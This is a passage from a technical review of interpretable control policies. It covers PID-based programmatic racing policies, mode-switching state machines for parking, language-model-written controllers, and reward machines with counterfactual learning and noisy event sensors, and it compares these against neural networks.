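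Designers can add monitors for other goals. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints within its remaining budget and without entering restricted areas. Each new goal needs its own condition and a response for when that condition fails, and these responses can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate fallbacks handle the two dangers in order of urgency, the aircraft may avoid the ground by crossing the boundary.

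## Race cars and parking: programs and state machines as policies

A verified fallback limits what a network can do, but people still can't read the network itself. Some researchers leave the network out of the finished controller and use a programmatic policy, which is a policy written in a small programming language. People design the language, which determines what kinds of modes and switching conditions are possible, and search or learning then finds the program. Advocates say these policies are easier to read and verify than networks and cope better with situations outside their training. Much of the early evidence came from two tasks, racing a car and getting one out of a parking space. A group that revisited both tasks in 2025 found the case for better generalization weaker than it had seemed.

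### Switching between PID controllers

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, worked with TORCS, a car-racing simulator. The controller reads 29 sensors and sets the acceleration and steering.

They built their programs from PID controllers, a standard tool in control engineering. A PID controller has a target for some reading, and its error is the target minus the reading. It adds up three terms, each multiplied by a coefficient:

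- P (proportional) is the current error.
- I (integral) is the sum of recent errors, here the last five. It corrects a small error that persists.
- D (derivative) is the change in the error since the previous reading. It damps sudden movements.

The grammar of the language, slightly simplified, has three rules:

- A program E is either a controller C or "if B then E else E".
- A controller C is c₁P + c₂I + c₃D for one sensor.
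- A condition B is "this weighted sum of current readings is above 0", or several such conditions joined by "and" or "or".

People therefore specified that the car would switch between PID controllers. The search determined how many controllers to use, which sensors they read, their coefficients and the switching conditions. It could nest up to five "if" statements.

For Aalborg, the harder of two training tracks, the search found an acceleration program with two branches. The target engine speed is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line and 0.40 otherwise. Positions run from −1 at one edge of the track to 1 at the other, and engine speeds run from 0 to 1. Both branches use the coefficients 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79.

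Suppose the last five engine speeds were all 0.42. On the centre line, each error is 0.02, and the output is 3.97 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.10 + 48.79 × 0, or about 0.08, so the car accelerates. Away from the centre line, each error is −0.02 and the output is about −0.08. The outputs of the two branches differ by about 0.16 for any readings.

The program picks a branch from the latest reading and stores no mode, like the thermostat with no memory, so it could switch at every step. *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies* (2024) therefore classifies these programs as stateless. The central band is also only a thousandth of the track's width, so it is doubtful how much the branch contributes.

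### A search guided by a network

Small edits to a program can change its lap time erratically, so searching directly for the fastest program works badly. Verma and colleagues' method, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), instead searches for a program that imitates a trained network.

1. Train a network to drive by reinforcement learning, and record what it observes and does over a lap.
2. Find several programs that imitate these actions, test them on the track, and start from the one with the highest reward.
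3. Drive a lap with the current program. For each situation it meets, record what the network would have done, and add this to the examples.
4. Try programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first. Tune their coefficients to match the network on all the examples, and keep the closest match.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops improving.

Step 3 matters because an imperfect program soon gets into situations that never arise when the network drives. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either track. The search also failed when the researchers removed the restriction to PID controllers.

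| Controller | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program found by NDPS | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program with no "if" statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without a network to imitate | 2:07.09 | None in 12 hours |

The NDPS programs were 13 percent slower than the network on the easier track and 45 percent slower on Aalborg. Branching saved about six seconds on Aalborg but only 0.04 seconds on the easier track, where Verma and colleagues treat a difference of under a second as no difference. Most of the performance evidently came from PID control rather than having modes.

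The programs finished all four unfamiliar tracks that Verma and colleagues tried, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also steered more smoothly and withstood sensor failures better. When the two sensors that the program relies on each failed half the time, the program drove 1,976 metres on the easier track and the network drove 21.

A weakness of NDPS, though, is that it copies a finished network. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) repeated the training 25 times on each of five tracks. The NDPS programs crashed in exactly the same share of runs as the networks they imitated, from 24 percent on one track to 92 percent on another.

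Their alternative, PROPEL, starts from a slow, hand-written PID controller. It adds a network's output to this program's and trains the network while keeping the program fixed. It then searches for a new program that imitates the two combined. Once it has one, it discards the network and repeats the process. REVEL improves its safety shields with much the same loop. PROPEL's programs crashed in 4 to 16 percent of runs. On the Aalborg track, their median lap took 147 seconds, compared with 163 for NDPS and 101 for the network.

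PROPEL's results on unfamiliar tracks were less impressive than those of 2018. Its five tracks allow 20 pairings of a training track with a different test track. The programs finished most runs in 10 of these pairings, and the networks in only 2. But on two of the tracks, most of the networks crashed even when they had trained there, so the 8 pairings that used those tracks for training provide little evidence about generalization. In the other 12, the programs finished most runs in 5 and the networks in 2, and the networks were faster in both.

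### A state machine for leaving a parking space

Stateless programs are a poor fit for a car boxed in between two others. In the middle of the gap, the right action depends on whether the car is on its way forward or back. Inala and colleagues therefore learned policies that store a mode. They define such a policy as a tuple ⟨M, H, G, mₛ, mₑ⟩:

- M is a finite set of modes, with a start mode mₛ and an end mode mₑ.
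- H contains a function H_m for each mode m, which turns an observation into an action.
- G contains a function for each ordered pair of modes, which turns an observation into a number. If the number for the pair (m, m′) is 0 or more, the policy may switch from m to m′.

At each step the policy takes the action that H_m gives for its current mode. It then makes the possible switch with the highest number, or stays in the same mode if no switch is possible. The policy is the controller part of a hybrid automaton, without the equations for how the car moves.

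The machine for the parking task has three working modes. The speeds, steering angles and thresholds were all learned.

| Mode | Speed | Steering angle | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | To forward-left, immediately |
| Forward-left | 2.4 | 0.35 | To back-right if the car in front is within 0.31; to straighten if the sideways position is −1.13 or less |
| Back-right | −2.0 | −0.09 | To forward-left if the car behind is within 0.33 |
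| Straighten | 1.6 | −0.35 | To end if the heading is 1.58 or less |

The sideways position becomes more negative as the car moves out into the lane. A heading of about 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees, is parallel to the lane. In a gap that takes two reversals, the machine runs as follows:

1. It enters forward-left, and the car pulls out until the car in front is 0.31 away.
2. It switches to back-right. Reversing with the wheels turned right swings the nose further toward the lane.
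3. The car behind is now 0.33 away, so the machine switches to forward-left again.
4. The nose still doesn't clear the car in front. The distance falls to 0.31 and the car reverses a second time.
5. The machine returns to forward-left. This time the sideways position reaches −1.13 first, so it switches to straighten.
6. The car turns right as it drives forward. When its heading falls to 1.58 it is parallel to the lane, and the machine ends.

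A tighter parking gap needs more reversals, which the same state machine can make by repeating its loop. Inala and colleagues call this inductive generalization, meaning that a policy trained on tasks with a few repetitions also handles tasks that need more.

### Adaptive teaching

The state machine is simple to run, but ordinary optimisation gets stuck trying to find it because a slightly different threshold can change the whole sequence of modes. Inala and colleagues divided the work between a teacher, which finds ways to get the car out, and a student, which turns them into one state machine.

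The teacher produces a separate plan for each training start. A plan is a list of actions with durations, such as "forward-left for two seconds, then back-right for one", and has no conditions or loops. Such plans are fairly easy to find with a model of how the car moves, but each works for only one start. The teacher picks the plan τ that maximises

λR(τ) + log p(τ | π)

R(τ) is 0 if the plan reaches the goal safely and negative otherwise. The other term is higher for plans that the current student π is more likely to produce, so it moves the teacher toward plans that the student can express. Without it, the teacher might handle two similar gaps in quite different ways, and no small state machine could reproduce both. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

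The student then searches for the machine most likely to produce all the teacher's plans. The plans don't show which mode each action belongs to, and ten plans of ten actions with four modes allow 4¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, too many to try. The student therefore uses expectation maximisation, which alternates between two calculations.

In one calculation, the student estimates how likely each action is to belong to each mode. In the other, it refits the modes using those probabilities. Suppose two actions have steering angles of 0.40 and 0.30, and belong to forward-left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The new steering angle for that mode is the weighted average, (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30) / 1.5 = 0.36. To set the switching conditions, the student searches for a sensor and threshold that would have triggered each switch when the teacher changed action, and not before.

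The teacher then revises its plans to suit the new student, and the cycle repeats. In an example with two starting points, the teacher's plans scored a perfect 0 both times. The student's scores rose from −0.30 and −0.36 in the first round to −0.15 and −0.04 in the second.

### The original results and a limit on size

Inala and colleagues tested the method on six tasks, including parking, flying a quadcopter past obstacles, and balancing a pole on a cart. The test versions were harder or longer than the training versions. The state machines succeeded in every test run on four tasks, but on the two quadcopter tasks the quadcopter sometimes collided near the end of the course. Most of the neural networks did well in training but badly in the tests, except on two tasks where they also did well in the tests. Optimising a state machine directly, without a teacher, worked poorly even in training.

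The comparison was not entirely even, because the teacher had a model of the physics while the networks learned by trial and error. Inala and colleagues reply that most of the networks were nearly perfect in training, so a lack of information doesn't explain why they did worse in the tests. The researchers also trained each method five times and reported the run that did best in training, so the results don't show how often each one fails.

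No machine needed more than four modes. Inala and colleagues warn that larger machines would probably need different algorithms, because the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes, and the training data may have to grow with it. With four modes, there are 12 possible switches between modes, and if each can be present or absent, there are 2¹², or 4,096, possible structures. With eight modes, there are 56 possible switches and about 72 quadrillion structures.

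### Do programs really generalize better?

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the earlier comparisons had handicapped the networks. On the race track, they thought the programs might transfer well simply because they drove slowly. They trained new networks with the reward

βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

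where V is the car's speed, θ its angle to the track and d its distance from the centre. The earlier networks had β = 1, and the new, cautious ones had β = 0.5. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward is V(β − |d|). If the edge of the track is at a distance of 1, going faster pays anywhere on the track when β is 1, but only in the middle half when β is 0.5.

| | NDPS program | Original network | Cautious network |
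|---|---|---|---|
| Easier track (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| Two unfamiliar tracks | 1:40 and 1:51 | Crashed on both | 1:48 and 1:54 |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Two unfamiliar tracks | 3:16 and 3:19 | Crashed on both | 3:13 and 2:46 |

The cautious networks were hard to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to complete the easier track, and 76 percent of those finished one unfamiliar track and 69 percent the other. Only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, but all four finished both unfamiliar tracks, with better average times than the program.

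So networks can generalize in this task, and the original experiment was misleading on this point. On the easier track, the program was 16 seconds a lap faster than the cautious networks and still transferred to both new tracks, so slow driving doesn't necessarily explain the programs' success. Rajabpour and colleagues also suggest that programs benefit from using few sensors, because a network that reads all of them can learn coincidences in its training data.

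Rajabpour and colleagues tested this idea in Karel, a grid world where a simulated robot moves and handles markers. Earlier work had found that programs transferred from small grids to 100-by-100 grids and networks didn't. But the programs could sense only the neighbouring cells, while one type of network received the entire grid as input. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local input as the programs, plus a record of its last action. It got perfect scores on the large grids in four of five tasks, including two where the earlier programs had scored 0.21 and 0.45. Both the network and the programs failed on the fifth task.

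### Four ways to read the parking results

The parking results are harder to interpret. Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks, and tested each from 100 starts with gaps like those in training and 100 with tighter gaps.

| | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved all 100 training starts | 6% | 40% |
| Solved all 100 test starts | 6% | 0% |
| Average success, training | 26% | 86% |
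| Average success, test | 16% | 18% |

The share of controllers that solved every test start matters to an engineer who can train many and keep the best. State machines did better by this measure, but only two of 30 succeeded, compared with none of the 15 networks. If networks also had a one-in-fifteen chance of solving every test start, 15 attempts would produce no successes about 36 percent of the time.

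Average success is the chance that a randomly chosen controller gets out of a randomly chosen gap. On the tighter gaps, the two types perform about equally poorly.

Rajabpour and colleagues also compare the drop in success rate from training to test, which is 10 percentage points for the state machines and 68 for the networks. This suggests that what the machines learned carries over better. But the measure favors the machines, because they succeed only 26 percent of the time in training and so can't drop by more than 26 points.

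The best evidence for state machines comes from the controllers that solved every training start, which were two state machines and six networks. Apparently the same two machines also solved every test start, but none of the six networks did. An engineer usually has to choose a controller by its performance in training, and in this small sample a perfect training record predicted a perfect test record only for the machines.

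The table also changes how to interpret the 2020 results. If only one machine in fifteen is fully reliable, five attempts will produce at least one such machine about 29 percent of the time. Inala and colleagues may have been lucky, or the later experiment may have differed in some way that hurt the machines. Either way, finding the right machine is much less dependable than the original results suggested.

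Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that researchers should test programs on tasks that require skills networks struggle to learn, such as keeping an ordered list of places still to explore. When they had a language model write programs for a sparse maze, it produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that works on mazes of any size. Their network scored about 0.1 out of 1 even on small mazes. This comparison is also uneven, because the program reads the complete map and the goal's position, whereas the task as they describe it lets the agent sense only neighbouring cells.

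### Larger programs and less readable switches

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, tried to scale up state machines by making each mode a whole program. A mode might be a loop for walking along a wall and picking up every marker, whereas each mode in the parking machine is one fixed action. Their method, POMP, searches for programs that earn some reward on their own, differ from each other, and work well in sequence. The researchers set the number of modes by hand, using three or five.

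The switching rule is a neural network that runs when a mode's program finishes. It takes the state of the grid and the current mode and outputs a probability for each possible next mode. On five Karel tasks that take thousands of steps, POMP beat all the methods it was compared with. In a task of repeatedly climbing up and down stairs, it scored 0.76, while an ordinary network scored 0 and the same mode programs with random switching scored 0.02. The ordinary network was clearly better on two of the ten shorter tasks.

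POMP uses a readable program in each mode and a neural network to switch between modes, the reverse of the thermostat with written thresholds and a network inside each mode. Readers can see what POMP does in a mode, but not why it changes modes. Lin and colleagues address this by extracting a state machine from the switching network after training.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policy for Generalization within Task Domain*, went further in the same direction. Their policies have an explicit "if-then-else" structure with visible branches, but each condition is a recurrent network, so the rule for taking a branch can't be read from the program. After training on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with one to four discs, their policy solved the seven-disc version in 151 steps, while the best of the other methods took 250.

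Other researchers keep readable conditions but use ordinary gradient methods to search for the program. They train a weighted mixture of many possible programs, then keep only the most likely one. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) show in *DiPRL* that this last step can ruin a good policy. If the top program has a weight of 0.5, the step discards half of the mixture that produced the behaviour. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, performance collapsed at this step, halfway through training, and never recovered.

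DiPRL penalises uncertainty about the program's structure during training, so that the weight gradually concentrates on one program. The other programs are discarded, and their combined weight is at most 1 − e^(−H), where H is the entropy, a measure of that uncertainty. With an entropy of 0.05, at most about 5 percent of the weight is discarded. One resulting program balances a pole on a cart perfectly with a single condition, which uses a weighted sum of four readings to choose between left and right. Such a condition is easy to understand with four readings but would be much harder with dozens.

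### Programs written by language models

Language models can write ordinary Python, so researchers no longer need to design a special language. In LEMCA, for instance, a model proposes the modes themselves. But models are poor at guessing numbers, as *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) points out. Researchers therefore often have the model write the structure and use a conventional optimiser to set the constants.

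*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write and revise programs that play video games and control simulated robots. In Pong, an early program moved the paddle toward the ball's current position and kept arriving late. Given a record of the game, the model changed the program to aim for where the ball would be five ticks later, and the score rose from −8 to +18. On three of six Atari games, the programs beat a network trained for 20 million steps, usually after fewer than 60,000 steps of their own. These scores are the best single episode in each run, which favours players whose scores vary widely.

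The revisions often made the program worse. In 72 percent of Atari episodes, the program scored below the best one already found, so the system has to keep a copy of the best. But the finished programs were easy to adapt. In Flappy Bird, where the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes, three programs trained on the normal game kept the bird flying under stronger gravity and with narrower gaps. When other changes to the physics made a program fail, refitting its constants often fixed it, but reversed gravity would have required a new structure.

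Ahmed and colleagues used no branching in their controllers for walking robots. The model writes a list of features, such as a joint's angle or a regular rhythm, and the controller is a weighted sum of them. Each feature has a meaning, but the controller has no discrete modes.

Papers on several related systems report results close to those of neural networks. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) matches a standard learning algorithm on two control tasks, and *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) reports competitive landings in a lunar lander simulation. However, these are familiar test problems. *EliteTable* (2026), which also improves programs by repeated revision, acknowledges that the model may have seen solutions during its training and that a fair comparison with neural training has yet to be made.

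For physical robots, the survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) finds that whether programs beat networks depends on the conditions. It also describes a testing error similar to those Rajabpour and colleagues looked for. Three large robot-control networks had scored at most 1 percent on tasks with changed goals, but the released test code still gave them the instructions for the old goals. When the networks received the right instructions, the programs' average lead shrank but didn't disappear.

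### Which policies have proofs

Verma and colleagues proved two properties of the Aalborg acceleration program. One is that if the engine speed changes by less than 0.006 in total over the last six readings, the acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. The program is short enough to check this by hand. The changed readings can alter the output by at most 0.32, and a switch between branches can add 0.16, for a total of 0.48. The other property is that the command stays between −54.53 and 53.03, which they admit is not very useful, because the simulator limits commands to a much narrower range. For a PROPEL program, verification software proved a similar smoothness property in 0.49 seconds.

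All of these are open-loop properties, so unlike the proof for the F1/10 racing car, they don't rule out a crash.

The parking machine has no closed-loop proof either, although its three working modes, constant actions and known car model seem to make it a good candidate for one. Inala and colleagues support their claim of interpretability by editing the machine by hand. They raised the steering angle to its maximum and let the car come within 0.1 of its neighbours before switching, and the car followed a new path out of the gap. This shows that people can roughly predict the effect of a change, but not that the edited machine is safe in every gap, and a threshold of 0.1 leaves less room for error than 0.31.

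| Policy | What people can read | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| NDPS and PROPEL programs | Modes and switching conditions | Proofs about single steps |
| Parking machine | Modes and switching conditions | Edits by hand |
| POMP | Modes; switching only after extraction | Called interpretable |
| Wu and colleagues | Branches, but not their conditions | Tests of performance only |
| DiPRL | Modes and switching conditions | Called interpretable |
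| Ahmed and colleagues | Python code | Called interpretable, with examples |

Proofs can go much further when the task is discrete. In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026), a language model writes a program for a family of planning problems and a proof that the program solves every problem in the family. The proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and the program doesn't have to be easy to read for the proof to hold. A proof for a car's controller would be harder because it would also have to cover continuous motion and imperfect sensors.

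## Reward machines: modes in the task description

The modes of the parking machine are ways of driving, but modes can also be stages of a task. For example, a robot delivering coffee to an office must first get the coffee and then go to the office, whatever route it takes. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that tracks which stage the task has reached and determines the reward at each stage. The designer specifies the stages and the rules for moving between them, and the robot learns how to act through reinforcement learning.

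*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) points out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program's structure from the learner. A learner that knows a task has two stages can use this to learn faster.

### The coffee task

The robot moves one square at a time on a grid of 108 squares. Two squares have coffee stands, one is the office, and some hold decorations, which break if the robot steps on them. The robot earns a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking anything.

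A simple reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, F, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩:

- U is a finite set of stages, and u₀ is the first one.
- F is a set of end points, where the task stops.
- δᵤ takes the current stage and the events that have just occurred, and returns the next stage or an end point.
- δᵣ takes the same two inputs and returns the reward.

In the full version, δᵣ gives each stage its own reward function, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much force a robot's joints apply.

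A labelling function L(s, a, s′) takes a single step, from position s to position s′ by action a, and returns the named events that occurred. In the coffee task, it returns "coffee" if the robot has stepped onto a square with a coffee stand. The task then needs only two stages.

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| No coffee | Coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
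| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

The stage is an explicit mode because a named variable stores it and the policy can act differently in each stage. The designer wrote the modes and the rule for switching between them.

### Why the reward no longer depends on the past

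The coffee task doesn't fit the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which the reward for a step depends only on that step. When the robot steps from the corridor into the office, it should earn 1 if it picked up coffee earlier and 0 if it didn't, even though its position, action and next position are the same in both cases.

The solution is to give the learner the pair ⟨s, u⟩, where s is the position and u is the stage. The pair ⟨corridor, has coffee⟩ always earns 1 for stepping into the office, and ⟨corridor, no coffee⟩ always earns 0. The next pair is just as well defined:

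p′(⟨s′, u′⟩ | ⟨s, u⟩, a) = p(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

The robot moves as before, and the reward machine adds no randomness. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process whose states are 216 pairs instead of 108 positions. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can run on it, and any algorithm guaranteed to find an optimal policy still has that guarantee.

### One step, an update for every stage

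Q-learning is a standard algorithm that stores an estimate q(s, u, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes action a. After each step, it moves the estimate part of the way toward a target:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α × (r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a))

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions available next. If the step ends the task, the target is just r.

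Ordinary Q-learning updates one estimate per step. Toro Icarte and colleagues noticed that a learner that has the reward machine can update more than one. After any real step, it can look up what the reward and the next stage would have been at every other stage, and update those estimates too. They call these extra updates counterfactual experiences.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The robot has no coffee. Twice it wanders from square X to square Y, which is next to the office, and then into the office.

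| Real step | New estimate at "no coffee" | New estimate at "has coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| First walk, X to Y | 0 | 0 |
| First walk, Y to office | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |
| Second walk, X to Y | 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225 |
| Second walk, Y to office | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75 |

The robot has begun to learn the route to the office for when it is carrying coffee, even though it has never held a cup or earned a reward. Ordinary Q-learning would have updated only the middle column and learned nothing about deliveries.

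The extra updates are valid because the stage is only a record and doesn't affect how the robot moves. With a table of estimates, the method still converges to an optimal policy, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every situation.

The original version of the method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate set of estimates for each stage. The later version is identical when the estimates are stored in tables. With neural networks, the original trains one network per stage, much like the racing car's networks, while the later version trains a single network that takes the stage as an input. The two versions performed about equally well in a test with moving balls, but the single network needed three layers of 1,024 units, while each separate network had six layers of 64. Counting only the weights between hidden layers, the single network is about a hundred times as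 large as each separate one. An engineer who wanted to verify the policy would probably prefer the small networks.

### Small rewards along the way

A robot that gets no reward until it delivers the coffee may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Reward shaping adds smaller rewards along the way. It gives each stage a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next stage) − Φ(current stage) to the reward at each step.

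Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the reward machine alone. With γ = 0.9, they are −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "has coffee" and 0 for the end state. A step that doesn't change the state then earns an extra 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 without coffee and 0.1 with it, so the robot has an immediate incentive to get coffee.

Breaking a decoration now earns 0.9 or 1, but this doesn't change which policy is best. The discounted extra rewards add up to 0.9 on every possible run, so only the original reward can make one policy better than another. For example, a robot that breaks a decoration on its first step gets 0.9 at once, while one that wanders forever gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 and so on, which also adds up to 0.9.

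### The nearest coffee stand

The hierarchical method trains a separate option for each pair of connected stages. An option is a sub-policy with rules for where it may start and when it ends. For example, one option takes the robot from "no coffee" to "has coffee" and receives a bonus when the robot reaches the second stage. A higher-level policy chooses which option to run next.

This often learns quickly, but it can settle on a worse route. In this corridor, S is the start, C is a coffee stand and O is the office:

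```
C  .  S  .  .  C  .  O
```

The left coffee stand is two steps away and the right one is three. The coffee option earns its bonus on arrival, so with γ = 0.9 the bonus is worth 0.9 at the left stand and 0.81 at the right, and the option learns to go left. But the office is seven steps from the left stand and only two from the right, so the trip takes nine steps via the left stand and five via the right. The delivery is worth 0.9⁸ = 0.43 via the left stand and 0.9⁴ = 0.66 via the right.

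More training won't fix this, because the option is already optimal for its own reward. The higher-level policy can't fix it either, since both stands lead to the same stage and the policy has only one option for reaching it. A designer could give each stand its own event and stage, but would have to anticipate the problem. Counterfactual updates avoid it because the value of picking up coffee at each stand accounts for the rest of the trip.

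### Grid worlds and a simulated cheetah

The 2022 journal version compared these methods on several tasks. The learning algorithms it used are now old, so the results are useful mainly for comparing the methods with each other.

In the office grid, the robot learned four tasks at once: delivering coffee, delivering mail, delivering both, and patrolling four locations. Over 60 runs, counterfactual updates quickly led to optimal behaviour on all four. The hierarchical method was ahead early but levelled off below the optimum. Ordinary Q-learning, which was given the stage but made no extra updates, was much slower. Toro Icarte and colleagues call it "hopeless" in a larger grid modelled on Minecraft, with ten crafting tasks such as making a bridge from wood and iron.

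They also used a simulated cheetah-like robot with six joints. In one task, it had to run back and forth between two points as often as it could in 1,000 steps. It averaged nine laps with counterfactual updates and about six with the hierarchical method. The hierarchical version ran at full speed until it reached each point and then overshot, because its options received no reward for being ready to turn around. Without either method, the robot was still no better than random after 30 million steps.

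In the other task, the robot had to reach a distant point by way of four closer ones. The hierarchical method did best, finishing in under 90 steps, because each option had a nearby goal and running fast was the right choice throughout. With counterfactual updates, the robot finished in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. Those updates help only if a step that is useless at one stage would have earned a reward at another, and the robot rarely got far enough for that.

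The extra updates also take time, as these average running times for learning several tasks at once show.

| | Ordinary updates | Counterfactual updates | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office grid, 4 tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Crafting grid, 10 tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Moving balls, 10 tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

For a physical robot this is usually a good trade, because computing is cheaper than practice.

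Reward shaping helped the non-hierarchical methods in the grids but didn't help in the continuous tasks.

### Proofs about the reward machine and about the robot

A reward machine is small and finite, so we can prove a good deal about it. For the coffee task, we can prove that no sequence of events earns the reward unless the robot picks up coffee before it reaches the office and breaks nothing on the way. Only one row of the table has a reward of 1, and that row starts from "has coffee". The only way into "has coffee" is a coffee event, and any decoration event ends the task with no reward. The proof covers event sequences of every length and doesn't depend on the policy, so it holds however the robot learns.

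The proof is about what earns the reward and doesn't establish what the robot will do. In the stage "has coffee", the robot should be heading for the office, but the policy for that stage may be a neural network that drives in circles or carries the coffee through a meeting. The convergence guarantee doesn't rule this out because it applies to tables of estimates, not to networks.

Even an optimal policy can break the decorations. Suppose a safe route to the office takes ten steps, and a shorter one takes eight but has a 10 percent chance that the robot slips into a vase. With γ = 0.9, the safe route has an expected return of 0.9⁹ = 0.39 and the risky one has 0.9 × 0.9⁷ = 0.43, so the optimal policy takes the risky route. A penalty for breakage could reverse this choice, but the policy would still trade the risk of breakage against time. Guaranteeing that nothing breaks would require a closed-loop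 proof that covers the network at each stage, like the one for the racing car.

In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) trained policies to pick up a red, a blue and a green ball in that order in a simulated 3D room, without picking up a box. Even with a reward machine written by experts and perfectly accurate event labels, the policies succeeded only 58 percent of the time.

The designer may also have left something out. If no event represents spilling the coffee, the reward machine can't penalise a spill. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't in general stop a learner from finding unintended ways to earn reward.

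### One false detection

Engineers can discard an ordinary reward function once training is over. Here the current stage is an input to the policy, so the reward machine and its labelling function have to keep running during deployment. If the coffee sensor fires by mistake in an empty corridor, the stage changes to "has coffee". No event changes it back, so the robot heads for the office without any coffee.

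This can happen often even with a good sensor. If the sensor fires by mistake on 1 percent of squares without coffee, a walk across 50 such squares has about a 40 percent chance of at least one false detection.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, calculate how far a robot should trust such a sensor. Suppose it is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Only 2 of the 108 squares have coffee, so when the sensor fires, the probability that the coffee is real is

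(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

The method, Prob-IRM, therefore gives the policy a probability for each stage instead of a single stage. After this detection, the robot assigns a probability of about 65 percent to "has coffee" and 35 percent to "no coffee". The policy can learn what to do when the stage is uncertain, perhaps by going back to check. But the design is harder to read, because an observer sees a list of probabilities rather than one active mode.

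The belief can also be too strong. If the robot stays on the same square for two more steps and the sensor keeps firing, the belief in "has coffee" rises to 88 and then 96 percent. The update treats the readings as independent, but whatever caused a false reading the first time may still be there to cause another. Parac and colleagues say this made little practical difference in their experiments.

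The experiments covered three office tasks and three tasks with moving balls. In most of them, only the sensor for the first event the robot needed was noisy. At the highest noise level, one detection in five was false. Prob-IRM, which also had to learn the reward machine, generally did about as well as a policy with a correct handwritten one, though it took longer. On the hardest office task, visiting four locations in order, its average fell at the highest noise level because of one difficult set of maps. An earlier method that treats every detection as true did well on the office tasks when the sensors were perfect, but much worse with noise.

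Parac and colleagues also trained a recurrent network, which has no reward machine and must keep its own memory of past events. It never reliably solved any of the office tasks, even with perfect sensors, and it solved two of the three ball tasks more slowly. This is one of the more direct comparisons between explicit and implicit memory. It is slightly biased toward explicit memory, because only the policies with reward machines received shaped rewards, but Prob-IRM performed nearly as well on the coffee task without them.

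Long tasks remain difficult. When one in five detections was false, Prob-IRM learned to visit three locations in order, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The chance of an error-free run shrinks exponentially with the number of events, so the learner sees too few such runs.

A reward machine that is correct for perfect sensors may also be a poor choice for noisy ones. When several sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned reward machines did better than the handwritten one. The handwritten version ends the task at once if coffee and office occur together, so sensor errors could shift a little of the robot's belief from the first stage straight to the end at every step. These shifts could add up until the run stopped too early.

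### Learning the reward machine from experience

If nobody has written a reward machine, a program can look for one that explains the rewards the robot has received. Most such methods look for the smallest reward machine consistent with every run so far, and search again when a new run contradicts it.

With noisy events, this would produce a reward machine full of rules that explain sensor errors. Prob-IRM instead samples ten possible event sequences from each noisy run and gives each sequence a penalty, with higher penalties for more frequent sequences. It then searches for the reward machine that minimizes the sum of its size and the penalties for the sequences it fails to explain. The method assumes that the robot always knows for certain whether it has finished the task or failed.

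The smallest reward machine that fits the data can mislead people who read it. Suppose the task is to bring coffee to the office, and the only way there is past the coffee stand. Every run that reaches the office then includes coffee, so the smallest machine has a rule only for reaching the office. It predicts every reward correctly in that building, but a person reading it wouldn't know that the task requires coffee, and a robot using it in another building would arrive without any.

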